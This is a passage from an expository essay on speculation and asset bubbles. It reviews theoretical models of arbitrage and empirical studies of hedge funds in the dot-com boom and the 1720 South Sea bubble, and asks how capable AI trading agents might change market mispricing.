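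A speculator deciding whether to buy at date 1 cares only about the price at date 2. That price depends on what the other investors will believe by then and how the feedback traders will respond, so a speculator who can predict both doesn't need to know what the share is worth.

Suppose the good news is a false rumour. The share is still worth 100 dollars, but at date 2 the passive investors will hear the rumour and believe that it is worth 110. Without speculators, the price at date 2 would be 10 dollars too high. The effect of adding speculators depends on what they are good at. Those who know only the value trade on 100 throughout. Those who know only the crowd can see at date 1 that the rumour is coming, but have no opinion of their own about the share, so at date 2 they accept the rumour like everyone else. Solving the model again for each kind gives these overpricings at date 2:

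| Speculators' share of the traders who care about value | They know only the value | They know both | They know only the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 | $18 | $20 |
| 50% | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| 90% | $1 | $2 | $20 |

In this model, speculators who know only the true value always correct the error, while those who know only how the feedback traders will behave always double it. Speculators who know both make the error worse until their share exceeds β/α, which here is a half, and reduce it after that. They still buy ahead of the feedback traders, but at date 2 they sell short on the basis of the true value, and the more of them there are, the lower the price they can expect.

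In this model, AI agents that got better at predicting other traders but not at valuing assets would belong in the last column. If they also became good at valuing assets, they would move to the middle column, where the error falls as the number of such agents grows.

Speculators in this model cannot profitably start a trend without news or a rumour. A 20-dollar rise at date 1 would then attract only enough feedback buying to support a 10-dollar rise at date 2, and anyone who had joined in would lose money. In *A Model of Financial Market Control* (2022), however, speculators start a trend to "ignite" momentum traders, who follow price trends, and then trade against them at a profit. Very few of the pricing rules the study considers would prevent this by themselves. Many more would prevent it if somebody had the power to intervene in the market, and in equilibrium nobody would need to use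 that power.

You couldn't tell from speculators' profits which skill they have. In the rumour example, speculators who understand only the crowd believe at date 2 that the share is worth 110 dollars, so they sell it short at 120, and it then pays 100 on average. If they make up half of the traders who care about value, they earn 100 dollars between them, while the same number of speculators with both skills would earn 50. Both groups sell 5 shares short, but the first earns twice as much because it has driven the price twice as far above the share's value.

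## Why informed traders wait instead of selling

A trader who knows that a share is overpriced still has to decide when to sell it. If she knew which day the price would fall, she would sell the day before. Other informed traders would do the same, and their selling would bring the fall forward by a day. She would then have to sell a day earlier still, and so on back to when the share first became overpriced. By this reasoning, informed traders with enough money between them should prevent bubbles from starting.

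Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) show in *Bubbles and Crashes* that the reasoning fails if traders discover the mistake at different times. Their traders are collectively rich enough to correct the price, don't mind risk and have no deadline, so they avoid most of the difficulties that Shleifer and Vishny described. Each trader still holds shares for a while after learning that they are overpriced.

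### A queue in which nobody knows her place

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a share's price rises at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r. Real improvements justify the rise until some random moment. After that, in the simplest version, the share's value grows only at r. The moment arrives at a rate λ, so if λ is 0.05 a year, it has roughly a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year. Ordinary investors don't notice. They believe in a "new economy" and keep paying prices that rise at g.

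The arbitrageurs notice the overpricing one after another, over a period of length η. None of them knows whether she noticed early or late. If η is two years and she finds out today, the overpricing may have begun today, two years ago or at any time in between. Ordinary investors can absorb only a limited number of shares, so once a fraction κ of the arbitrageurs has sold, the price immediately drops to the share's value. If κ is a half, at most half the arbitrageurs can sell before the bubble bursts.

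Abreu and Brunnermeier measure overpricing as the part of the price that the value doesn't justify, so a share worth 100 dollars that sells for 125 is overpriced by 20 percent. Call this fraction β, and let h be the rate at which an arbitrageur expects a crash. She should sell once

h × β > g − r.

The left side is her expected loss from a crash, per year and per dollar invested, and the right side is the extra return she earns by staying in. If the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than cash and the share is overpriced by 20 percent, she stays in as long as the chance of a crash in the coming month is below about 8 percent. If the share is overpriced by 40 percent, that chance must be below about 4 percent.

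To estimate h, she can use the fact that the crash hasn't happened yet. In equilibrium, the arbitrageurs all wait equally long after finding out. So if her own time to sell comes and the price is still high, no more than a fraction κ can have found out before her. With κ at a half, she must be somewhere in the first half of the queue, and she is almost equally likely to be anywhere in it. With η at two years, that half takes a year to fill, so she expects a crash at a rate of about one a year. The exact rate is λ/(1 − e^(−ληκ)). Putting this into the selling rule gives the overpricing at which the bubble bursts:

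β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ.

When λ is small, this is close to (g − r) × ηκ, the price's excess growth over the time it takes a fraction κ of the arbitrageurs to find out.

The formula holds only if the overpricing it gives is larger than what would build up if everyone sold as soon as they found out, because otherwise nobody would want to wait. The overpricing must also be smaller than the level at which ordinary investors would lose faith on their own.

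### Learning faster and learning together

Suppose that the price outgrows cash by 20 percentage points a year, λ is 0.05 and κ is a half. Provided that ordinary investors don't lose faith first, the model gives these results:

| Time for all arbitrageurs to find out (η) | Overpricing at the crash if each sells on finding out | Overpricing at the crash if they wait | How long each one waits |
|---|---|---|---|
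| 6 months | 4.9% | 5.0% | 2 days |
| 2 years | 18.1% | 19.5% | 1 month |
| 4 years | 33.0% | 38.1% | 5 months |
| 6 years | 45.1% | 55.7% | 13 months |

If the arbitrageurs take six months to notice the overpricing instead of two years, it falls from 19.5 percent of the price at the crash to 5 percent. A share worth 100 dollars would reach about 105 dollars instead of 124. This counts in favour of the optimistic view of AI, because agents that all spotted a mistake within days would leave almost no bubble to profit from.

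Most of the improvement comes from arbitrageurs learning of the overpricing sooner, and little comes from their riding the bubble less. In the two-year case, the overpricing would reach 18.1 percent even if every arbitrageur sold as soon as she found out, because those who haven't yet found out are still willing to hold the share. Deliberate waiting adds only 1.4 percentage points. Waiting becomes a serious problem when awareness spreads slowly, and in the six-year case it adds more than 10 percentage points.

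The period η is the gap between when the first and last arbitrageurs learn of the overpricing. An agent that spots mispricing a year before its rivals doesn't close this gap. If it could also work out exactly when the overpricing began, it would know when the crash was due and could sell just beforehand. A small trader's sale would not bring the crash forward, so one agent with this ability could profit without correcting the overpricing. If every agent had it, the bubble would disappear.

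If awareness spreads slowly enough, the arbitrageurs have no effect on how long the bubble lasts. Suppose ordinary investors would lose faith once the price was twice the value, which is an overpricing of 50 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the arbitrageurs would never burst the bubble if it took more than about five years and four months for all of them to find out about it. When the bubble ended, at most about 65 percent of them would know about it, and some would have sold.

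So the model can produce weak correction or none, but not amplification, because Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the price rises at rate g, whatever the arbitrageurs do, until enough of them have sold. In a real market, holding a share instead of selling it presumably helps to keep its price up. In *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, Doblas-Madrid (2012) notes that such models are commonly criticized for the weak response of prices to sales and for relying on irrational investors. The paper presents a version in which everyone is rational, but it needs investors' resources to grow rapidly and without end, which Asako, Funaki and colleagues (2017) call controversial in *(A)symmetric Information Bubbles*. Araujo and Doblas-Madrid (2026) have since extended that version by deriving dividends from technology and prices from what investors can afford to pay. Informed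 traders can therefore have reason to wait even if every investor is rational, though only if money keeps flowing into the market.

### Why news can set off a crash

Suppose again that it takes two years for all the arbitrageurs to find out that the share is overpriced. If the bubble lasts that long, they will all know. But Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of notes on Abreu and Brunnermeier's paper, points out that it takes four years for them all to know that they all know. The overpricing never becomes common knowledge, which would require everyone to know it, to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Without common knowledge, traders can't work backwards from the last day.

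A public event can help informed traders sell at the same time. Abreu and Brunnermeier add unexpected events to their model that carry no information about the share's value. They look at an equilibrium in which every arbitrageur who notices such an event sells. If enough of them already know about the overpricing, the price collapses. News can therefore move a price by far more than its content justifies, because traders learn from it what other traders are about to do.

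If too few arbitrageurs know about the bubble when the event happens, the price holds, and they all learn that the bubble is younger than they had feared. Even those who had sold before the event buy back in, and for a while the bubble is less likely to burst than if the event had never happened. A sudden price drop can work the same way, leading to either a full crash or a rebound.

Dates that everyone can foresee have no such effect. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's example, if traders planned to sell on Friday 13 April 2001, each would want to sell just before it. There is also an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the news, so what counts as a signal is partly a matter of fashion. Traders watched the trade figures in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s they ignored those and watched the statements of Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank.

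AI agents that read every announcement within seconds would find it easier to sell at the same time. In this model, selling at the same time can only shorten bubbles, though prices would correct all at once.

### Waiting games in the laboratory

In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) tested a small version of the model. Players in groups of six could leave the game at any time, and the payoff for leaving grew by 2 percent a period. Once three had left, the game ended and the other three received only the payoff from an earlier, random moment. Each player learned at some point after that moment that it had passed, but not how long ago.

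Players waited in every version of the game, and they waited longer when the signals were more spread out. In some versions they could see one another leave. In theory, everyone can then infer from the first departure that the game is nearly over, so they should all leave at once. The players behaved much as the theory predicts, waiting at first and then rushing out together.

*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* replicated the main results with two groups of subjects. These players sold sooner than the theory predicted, but with repeated play they learned to wait longer, which brought them closer to the prediction. Skill at this game makes people wait longer to sell, as long as they still receive their signals at different times.

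Asako and colleagues studied what happens when all traders learn at the same time that a share is overpriced. They had 210 Japanese students play a trading game in groups of five, in which the price grew by about 5 percent a period and crashed after three sales. In some sessions, all five players learned immediately when the share had become overpriced. In others, three learned immediately and two learned either two or five periods later, and players didn't know whether they had learned early or late. The theory predicts that players won't wait before selling when everyone learns together, but will wait up to about 4 periods when some learn two periods late and up to about 12 when some learn five periods late.

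Beginners did the reverse, holding the share for longer when everyone had learned at once. As they gained experience, that bubble shrank and then disappeared, while the one based on staggered signals stayed about the same size. Learning about a mistake together therefore seems to help only once people have learned how others will use the knowledge. AI agents may need less practice than the students did, and a later section covers how they have behaved in experimental markets.

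### The crowd may get worse before it gets better

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, arbitrageurs can wait as long as they like, but most real traders have to show results by some date, which may come before the price recovers.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, call the danger that noise traders' opinions will become even more extreme *noise trader risk*. In their two-asset model, described earlier, both assets are worth 1 and the safe one always costs that much. If the noise traders are neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average, the other one's price is

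price = 1 + μρ/(1 + r) − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²).

Here μ is the noise traders' share of the market, ρ is their current error about the next price, σ² is how much that error varies, and γ is how strongly investors dislike risk. The middle term makes the price swing with the noise traders' error. The last term is the permanent discount that investors demand for bearing those swings.

If sophisticated investors replace half the noise traders, the price swings halve and the discount falls to a quarter of its size. De Long and colleagues therefore describe rational speculation as "always stabilizing" in their model, but the correction is weak because the price never settles at 1 while any noise traders remain.

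The sophisticated investors already know that the asset is worth exactly 1, so judging value better wouldn't strengthen the correction. A longer horizon would, because an investor who can wait longer collects more dividends before she has to sell and has more chances to sell at a good price. An investor who never had to sell could short the safe asset, buy the cheaper one, and use the dividends she received to pay those she owed. She would keep the price difference and never have to close the position. Even a tiny number of such investors would push the price to its full value.

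Closed-end funds are a fairly clean example of people knowing the value and still not correcting the price. Such a fund owns a portfolio of shares, and its own shares trade on the stock exchange. Anyone can look up what the portfolio is worth, yet the fund's shares have often sold for much less. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel recommended buying funds at discounts of 20 to 30 percent, and noted that buyers would do well unless the discounts widened. Discounts narrow sharply when a fund announces that investors will be able to cash in their shares at full value. Arbitrageurs learn nothing new about the portfolio from the announcement, but they now know their wait will end. Management fees and taxes may explain part of the usual discount, but De Long and colleagues argue that they can't easily explain why the discounts of different funds rise and fall together, or why some funds start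 out at a premium.

An agent that could predict the crowd's mood would also escape noise trader risk, because it would know whether the mispricing was about to get worse. It could then safely trade against the crowd, but it could also profit by buying before the crowd does. De Long and colleagues suggest that a trader with a short horizon may well find buying ahead of the crowd's next change of mood more attractive than waiting for the mood to return to normal. Speculators amplified the error this way in the model with positive-feedback traders.

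### Clients who leave at the worst moment

Many traders have short horizons because they manage other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny model what happens when the clients can't tell whether a trade that has lost money so far is a good one or a bad one.

Suppose pessimists have driven the price of a share worth 100 dollars down to 70. Arbitrageurs know its value, and they manage 20 dollars for every share in existence. They spend it all, and the price rises to 90. Then the pessimists become gloomier, and without arbitrageurs the price would now be 60. If the arbitrageurs could still invest 20 dollars, they would hold it at 80. But they have lost money on the shares they bought at 90, and their clients withdraw some of what is left. For every 1 percent the arbitrageurs lose, the funds they manage shrink by 1.2 percent.

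The price then settles at 76.40 dollars, leaving the arbitrageurs with 16.40 dollars for each share in existence. They have had to sell nearly 4 percent of their holding, even though the return they could earn has risen from 11 percent, when they bought at 90 dollars, to 31 percent.

| | Price after the pessimism deepens |
|---|---|
| No arbitrageurs | $60 |
| Arbitrageurs whose clients withdraw money | $76.40 |
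| Arbitrageurs who can replace what they lost | $80 |
| Arbitrageurs with unlimited money | $100 |

The arbitrageurs still correct the price, since 76.40 is much closer to 100 than 60 is. Even if they had to sell everything, the price would only drop to where it would have been without them. Shleifer and Vishny accept that arbitrageurs in their model make money and move prices toward value on average, as Friedman expected, but add that they do the least good when prices are furthest from value.

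Arbitrageurs who foresee the danger can hold back some of their money. In this example, they do so if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 percent. At 50 percent, they invest only $17.40 at first, which lowers the first price from $90 to $87.40 but raises the second to $77.70. Holding money back spreads the pricing error more evenly over time but does not remove it.

Clients have good reason to withdraw their money after a loss, because they can't tell whether the loss came from bad luck, a worsening mispricing or an incompetent manager. If they were sure of the manager's ability, they would put the loss down to bad luck and might give him more money, because the trade had become more promising. For this reason, established funds probably lose clients less readily than new ones. Lenders can be even harder to reassure, and often demand repayment as soon as the investments no longer cover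 the debt. A manager's own boss may also order him to sell. Short sellers in a bubble have the same problem, as do funds that merely refuse to buy, such as the hedge fund Tiger in the dot-com boom.

Greater ability therefore helps with this obstacle only if other people can verify it. AI traders may have some advantage because an owner can run the same system through thousands of simulated markets, which nobody can do with a human fund manager. During a loss, the owner would still have to decide whether the real market had changed in a way the simulations left out.

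It isn't clear that impatient clients make markets worse overall. When a price recovers gradually, early gains attract new money, and arbitrageurs can use it to speed up the rest of the recovery. Shleifer and Vishny say they can't draw a general conclusion, and they limit their claim to extreme mispricings.

### Information that nobody else is using

Economists' standard reply to complaints about short-term trading was that a chain of short-term traders should value a share just as a single long-term owner would. Someone who plans to sell the share in an hour cares about its price then, which depends on what the next buyer expects the price to be an hour later, and so on.

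*Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) found a gap in this argument. In its model, a share's value is the sum of two factors, such as a drug company's current sales and its research prospects. Each speculator has time to study only one. Half of the speculators' orders go through early and half later, and then all the speculators sell.

If a share's true value becomes public before speculators sell, they profit most from information that others lack. When too many of them study the company's sales, the price already reflects sales, and studying its research becomes more profitable. Speculators therefore divide between the two in the way that makes prices most informative. If the value is still hidden when they sell, a speculator profits only if other people's later orders push the same information further into the price. A speculator who was the only one to study research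 would have to sell at a price that still ignored it. Everyone therefore studies the same factor, and the price leaves out the other. The speculators' orders are strategic substitutes when horizons are long and strategic complements when they are short.

Froot and colleagues worked through a case with 20 speculators and two equally useful factors. The speculators split evenly between the factors when there was a 25 percent chance that the value would become public in time. When the chance was 5 percent, most of them chose the same factor, and the speculators earned much less than they would have by splitting. Froot and colleagues also proved that speculators can profit from a signal unrelated to the share's value, provided that enough others trade on it and some traders still follow the value. Their simulations suggested that some speculators would choose to study such a signal instead of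 the value.

In 1988, a currency trader described his job in much the same way: "I can't afford to be five steps ahead of everybody else in the market."

This obstacle looks easier for capable agents to overcome than the previous two. The speculators herd because each can study only one factor, and an AI system that could study both in the time available wouldn't have to choose. It would still need to expect other traders to act on both before it had to sell. If most of the market could study only sales, even a good analysis of the research would earn nothing by the end of the week. In this model, a later group of informed traders who held the share until it paid out would also solve the problem, because they would value information about both factors and pay for both.

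### Trades that too many people have found

In his 2009 presidential address to the American Finance Association, *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, Froot's co-author Jeremy Stein gave two reasons to doubt that markets become more efficient as professionals take over from amateurs.

One is *crowding*. For many strategies, a trader can't tell how many others are making the same trade at the same time. This matters less if the strategy has an anchor. Someone who trades the gap between the London and Frankfurt bond contracts can watch it close as others join in, and stops when it is gone. But someone who buys shares because they have been rising has no independent estimate of what they are worth. The price may have risen because of news, or because many others with the same idea had already bought.

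A made-up example shows how this can turn correction into amplification. Good news adds 10 dollars to the value of a 100-dollar share, but ordinary investors react slowly and the price only rises to 105. Arbitrageurs have noticed that the first price change is usually half as large as it should be, so they buy whenever a price jumps. Each of them raises the price by 5 cents, and on a typical day there are 100 of them, so together they bring it to the correct price of 110. None of them knows what the share is worth or how many others are buying.

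| Arbitrageurs who turn up | Price | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105 | $5 too low |
| 100 | $110 | None |
| 200 | $115 | $5 too high |
| 300 | $120 | $10 too high |

With more than 200 arbitrageurs, the error is larger than with none. They all follow a rule that works on average, and the overshoot occurs even without amateurs chasing trends. If some of them also mistake the extra rise for new information, they will buy more.

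Whether greater capability removes this obstacle depends on which ability improves. Agents that can value the share will stop buying at 110, however many of them there are. Agents that have only become better at finding patterns in prices will not know when to stop, and if many of them find the same pattern, more of them will make the same trade and their number will be harder to guess. Knowing how many others were following the rule would also help, but competing traders have good reasons to keep their strategies secret.

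### Borrowed money

Stein's other reason for doubt is that arbitrageurs borrow, since correcting a small mispricing earns too little to be worthwhile otherwise. Say a fund puts up 20 dollars of its own, borrows 80 and buys 100 dollars' worth of underpriced shares. If the price falls by 5 percent, the shares are worth 95 dollars and the fund has 15 dollars of its own left. If its lender limits it to holding five times its own money, it can keep only 75 dollars' worth of shares and must sell 20 dollars' worth, about a fifth of its holding. A fund that had put up 50 dollars and borrowed 50 would have to sell only 5 dollars' worth to get back to holding twice its own money.

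These sales push the price down again. Other funds that own the same shares lose money and may have to sell too, so a small fall can become a crash even though the funds were right that the shares were cheap. Crowding makes this more dangerous because no fund knows how many others would have to sell alongside it.

When a sensible fund decides how much to borrow, it takes its own risk of a forced sale into account, but it has no reason to count the losses that its sale would cause other funds. Each fund therefore borrows more than would be best for the group. Stein argues that rules on how much capital funds must hold may sometimes help.

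More capable funds would not solve this problem, because the funds in Stein's model already borrow the amount that is best for themselves. Greater ability could make it worse, because an agent that estimates value more accurately has a safer trade, which justifies a larger loan, and its lenders will probably agree. An agent that foresaw the forced sales could keep cash to buy when they came, which would soften the fall in prices. It could also sell its own shares first and buy them back at a lower price from funds that are forced to sell, which would make the fall steeper.

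## What expert investors did in real and laboratory bubbles

In the models described so far, informed traders have several reasons to hold shares they know are overpriced. Finding out whether real experts do this is difficult because most keep their trades private and people still disagree about which prices were wrong. The dot-com boom is the best-documented case. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite a calculation that internet share prices at the peak made sense only if the average internet company's profits grew faster than those of some of the fastest-growing companies in history and investors accepted no return for decades.

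Researchers studied hedge funds, private investment funds whose managers can borrow, sell short and keep a share of the profits. These managers are probably the investors closest to the arbitrageurs of economic theory.

### What 53 hedge fund managers held

Managers with more than $100 million to invest must report their holdings of American shares to the US financial regulator every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel collected these reports for 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998 so that the sample wouldn't favour those who later did well. They counted as technology shares the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. They used sales because many of the companies had no profits. These shares roughly quadrupled in price in the two years to March 2000 and lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

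| | Technology's share of the hedge funds' portfolio | Technology's share of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 (peak) | 31% | 21% |

The funds' technology weight has to be compared with the market's because a rise in technology prices increases technology's weight in every portfolio that holds it, even if the owner does nothing. The gap between the two weights was widest in September 1999, after a quarter in which the funds had nearly doubled their technology weight. Technology shares almost doubled in price over the next five months.

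The reports leave out short positions, so the funds could have had hidden bets against technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore looked at the funds' returns. A fund with large hidden short positions in technology would have lost money whenever technology shares beat the market. Funds run by the five largest managers instead gained an extra 0.17 percent, on average, for each 1 percent by which technology beat the market. Many hedge funds did sell short, but mainly to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. Even the funds that specialise in short selling didn't single out technology until after July 1999, and they held only about 0.3 percent of hedge fund assets.

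The timing of the managers' sales is the best evidence that they hadn't simply fallen for the boom like everybody else. Technology shares peaked at different times, 285 of them in the first quarter of 2000 and another 198 two quarters later. On average, the hedge funds owned 0.54 percent of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40 percent by the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5 percent over the following quarter. Their other holdings did no better than average.

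Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers understood that prices would eventually fall. That seems likely, but the evidence covers only 12 quarters, and the 4.5 percent figure is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. A manager who predicted other investors' behavior well but had no opinion about value could also have produced this record.

The study shows that these experts rode the bubble, but not that they made it bigger. Brunnermeier and Nagel say they are not drawing conclusions about the funds' effect on prices, since the funds owned only 0.3 percent of American shares. A rough calculation from their figures supports this caution. In March 2000 the managers held about $49 billion of shares, and technology's share of their portfolios was ten percentage points above its share of the market. Ordinary investors with the same money would have held about $5 billion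 less in technology, a sector worth around $2,000 billion on average over the period. That difference was too small to have moved the price much by itself.

### Tiger and Soros

Two of the largest managers, Soros Fund Management and Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, had similar proportions of their stock portfolios in technology at the end of 1998 but ended up on opposite sides of the boom in 1999. In the spring, Soros decided that the boom was about to end. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later admitted that "we were too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". In the third quarter, Soros raised technology from less than 20 percent of its stock portfolio to about 60 percent. Tiger sold almost all its technology shares that year, and the returns of its Jaguar Fund suggest that it also held a modest short position.

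Tiger's clients began to leave. In October 1999 Tiger increased the notice they had to give from three months to six, but they still withdrew about a quarter of the Jaguar Fund's assets in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology prices began to fall. Soros's Quantum Fund attracted new money during the final rise. It lost some money when prices fell because it still owned a lot of technology stock, but it survived.

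This is very close to what Shleifer and Vishny predicted in 1997. While Tiger was selling technology shares, it helped slightly to correct the price. Once its clients wanted their money back, closing its positions would have pushed prices the wrong way. But these are only two firms, and Brunnermeier and Nagel picked them because they were the only large managers with complete records of clients' deposits and withdrawals. We can't tell from two cases how often clients punish managers who are right too early.

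### Who bought on the way up

The wider group of professional investors had enough money to matter. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, by Griffin, Harris and colleagues, combines the quarterly reports of 688 hedge fund firms and many other institutions with Nasdaq's trade records. Between January 1997 and March 2000, institutions made 63.6 percent of net purchases of technology shares by their own choice. Individuals accounted for the rest, 17 percent directly and 19.4 percent through money they put into mutual funds, which then had to invest it. In other industries, institutions made only 31 percent of purchases. Hedge funds gave technology the largest weight in their portfolios, but mutual funds and investment advisers put in more money.

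The institutions also sold sooner. Their net buying peaked on 7 March 2000, two days before the technology index did. By the end of April they had sold shares worth nearly 1 percent of the sector, while most groups of individual investors, especially customers of discount brokers, kept buying. The index fell 31.6 percent between 27 March and 28 April. Griffin and colleagues think this fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model best, because the informed investors held on and then sold at about the same time.

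"Institutions" is a broad category, though, and many fund managers may have believed in the boom. Six unusually clear mispricings offer a better test of what they knew. Each involved a carve-out, in which a company sells some of a subsidiary's shares to the public and keeps the rest. The subsidiary's share price rose so high that the parent's remaining stake was worth more than the whole parent company. Subtracting one from the other gave a negative value for the parent's other businesses, so anyone could see that something was wrong. Institutions nevertheless bought 1.5 percent of these subsidiaries, on average, between 60 and 12 days before the mispricing ended, and then began to sell. Traders who specialised in derivatives sold about 1 percent over the last 30 days, so at least one group of experts was pushing the price in the right direction.

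Griffin and colleagues argue that this buying raised prices. Institutions' purchases and share prices rose together, even on days without news about the company. Among the largest companies, the shares that institutions bought most heavily in the year before the peak fell furthest after it, mostly because institutions had bought those with the highest prices relative to sales. In that year, institutions bought 6.7 percent of the large technology companies, compared with 3.7 percent for individuals. If institutions had not bought those shares, other people would have had to buy them, probably at lower prices.

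That makes amplification plausible for institutions as a group, at least compared with a market without them and their money. But purchases and prices can also rise together because both respond to something else, and Griffin and colleagues accept that a sceptic could read their work as only a comparison of who bought and who sold. Companies might also have issued fewer shares if institutions had bought less. The supply of technology shares grew by $224.5 billion during the boom. A third of that came from companies listing for the first time, and another 17 percent came from insiders, such as founders and executives, selling shares in their own companies. These insiders knew the businesses better than fund managers did, and their sales helped to hold prices down, although insiders often sell for reasons other than thinking the shares are overpriced.

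### A London bank in 1720

*Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) examines the daily trading records of Hoare's Bank, a young London firm that traded shares in the South Sea Company, whose price soared and collapsed in 1720. Temin and Voth concluded that the bank, much like hedge funds, knew the shares were overpriced and bought them anyway. Restrictions on short selling did not hold it back, and unlike hedge funds, it had no outside investors who might withdraw their money.

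The bank made more than £28,000 trading South Sea shares, when £200 a year was a comfortable middle-class income, according to the study's introduction, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Prop Trading the South Sea Bubble* (2012). That was about 70 percent of the partners' capital in the bank. *Banking as an emerging technology* (Temin and Voth, 2006) reports that South Sea shares made up 14 percent of the bank's assets on 24 June 1720. The accounts valued these shares at roughly what they had cost, about 250 each, when the market price was 765. At market prices, they would have made up about a third of the bank's assets. The partners sold while prices were still high, and in November 1721 they withdrew over £27,000 of their trading profits.

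Temin and Voth think the bank held on because investors' enthusiasm was predictable and no event had yet prompted the sceptics to sell at the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that clients' impatience and limits on short selling fully explain why expert investors ride bubbles. But one small bank probably had little effect on the price.

Other investors made the same trade and lost. Isaac Newton sold his South Sea shares early, then started buying again in mid-June 1720 at about twice the price he had sold at, and kept buying until just before the collapse, according to Financial History (2018). Around the time he was buying, Hoare's held shares it had bought at 250. Thomas Guy, another sceptical investor, stuck to his view and founded Guy's Hospital with his profits. Braggion's *Credit Provision and Stock Trading* examined every transaction in the shares of three major British companies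 that year and found that people who had taken out loans tended to buy after prices rose and sell after they fell, and lost heavily. Buying into a bubble is therefore a poor sign of expertise, and Hoare's stood out because it knew when to sell.

### Evidence that hedge funds correct prices

Booms may be a misleading sample of how expert investors behave. *The Role of Hedge Funds in the Security Price Formation Process* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2015; final version 2018) examined American shares from 1981 to 2012, along with the holdings of 1,517 hedge fund firms. It concentrated on shares that seemed underpriced, meaning they earned more than standard models predicted given their risks.

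The more underpriced a share was, the more of it hedge funds tended to own. Underpriced shares with high hedge fund ownership later earned 0.44 percent a month more than their risk justified, compared with 0.09 percent for those with low ownership. Mispricing in the high-ownership shares was also more likely to disappear in the next quarter. Cao and colleagues found no such pattern for other institutions' holdings, and concluded that hedge funds both profit from mispricing and reduce it.

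This is what Friedman expected, and it is plausible given that hedge funds owned about 10 percent of American shares at their peak in 2007. But funds that were good at spotting which cheap shares were about to recover would produce the same figures without moving any prices. The evidence that institutions drove the dot-com boom has the same weakness. The extra return may also be fair compensation for some risk that the models leave out.

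The disagreement with Brunnermeier and Nagel is smaller than it looks. An investor can help correct an underpriced share just by buying it, without borrowing shares or risking an unlimited loss. If the price recovers slowly, she can wait, as long as her clients don't withdraw their money. Giannetti and Kahraman (2014), cited by Cao and colleagues, found that hedge funds with tighter restrictions on withdrawals trade more aggressively against mispricing, which fits what happened to Tiger. The same fund could therefore sensibly buy neglected shares because they are cheap and fashionable ones because their prices are about to rise.

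*The Role of Hedge Funds in Asset Pricing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that Chinese private funds preferred overpriced shares, and that overpricing lasted longer in the shares they owned. The funds reduced their holdings before prices collapsed. They didn't change their behaviour when the government relaxed its limits on short selling, which suggests that they had held overpriced shares by choice. The study covered 10,096 funds between 2007 and early 2016, and excluded the 300 shares in the main index because funds might have held those to hedge other positions. Its results are very different from those of Kokkonen and Suominen (2015), which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence that hedge funds reduce mispricing across the market as a whole.

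Zhang and colleagues say the funds "nurtured" mispricing, and they suggest that China's many inexperienced private investors made trends unusually profitable to follow. Their study comes closest, of the field studies here, to showing amplification. But a fund that wants to ride a trend will choose shares that are likely to stay overpriced, so the overpricing could have persisted without the fund. The study also relied on lists of each company's ten largest shareholders, which miss smaller holdings.

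Shares with high hedge fund ownership earned an abnormal return of 1.78 percent a month, but that was only about 4.8 percentage points a year, or 0.4 a month, more than shares with low ownership. Investors who held shares that the funds had largely ignored therefore earned most of the same abnormal return.

### Funds that ride the crowd's mood and funds that oppose it

The average behavior of hedge funds can hide a split between funds that correct mispricing and funds that ride it. Liang and Zhang tried to separate the two groups in a working paper quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Hedge Funds Ride Market Irrationality or Bet Against It?*. They used data on 5,617 hedge funds from 1994 to 2013 and a monthly survey of American consumers' optimism. They classed a fund as a rider if it was more exposed to the stock market when consumers were optimistic, and as an attacker if it was less exposed.

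By the usual statistical test, about 20 percent of the funds were riders and 4.6 percent were attackers. The test wrongly puts about 5 percent of funds in each group by chance, so there is little evidence that any funds were systematically attacking. When sentiment was high, 31.4 percent of funds were riders, compared with 17 percent when it was low. More than 60 percent of funds that mix several strategies were riders, but hardly any of the funds that balance their purchases with short sales were.

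The funds rode the technology boom but not the housing boom that ended in 2007. They also didn't ride for long. When Liang and Zhang compared the funds' positions with consumer sentiment a year later, more funds were betting against it than with it. The funds seem more likely to have planned to leave early than to have been carried away.

After adjusting for standard risks, Liang and Zhang found that riders earned 4.4 percent a year more than attackers. The advantage was about half a percent a month when sentiment was high and zero when it was low. Chen, Han and Pan (2021), in *Sentiment Trading and Hedge Fund Returns*, found a larger gap by a similar method. They ranked funds by how closely their returns followed changes in investor sentiment. The top tenth earned 0.59 percent a month more than the bottom tenth, or about 7 percent a year, and the gap was wider among skilled funds.

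These figures are relevant to Friedman's selection argument, which relied on destabilizing speculators losing money. If riders earn more than attackers, clients will move their money to riders, leaving fewer investors to correct prices when correction is most needed. However, neither study measured the funds' effect on prices. A fund can also profit from changes in mood by buying when others are gloomy and selling once they cheer up, which would steady prices.

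### Clever groups in the laboratory

Laboratory markets avoid two of the problems with field evidence, because the experimenter knows what the asset is worth and decides who takes part. In the standard design, introduced by Vernon Smith and colleagues in 1988, people trade an asset that pays a dividend in each of a fixed number of periods and is then worthless. If it pays 10 cents on average in each of 15 periods, it is worth $1.50 at the start and 10 cents just before the last payment. Everybody has the information to work this out, yet prices typically climb far above value and then crash.

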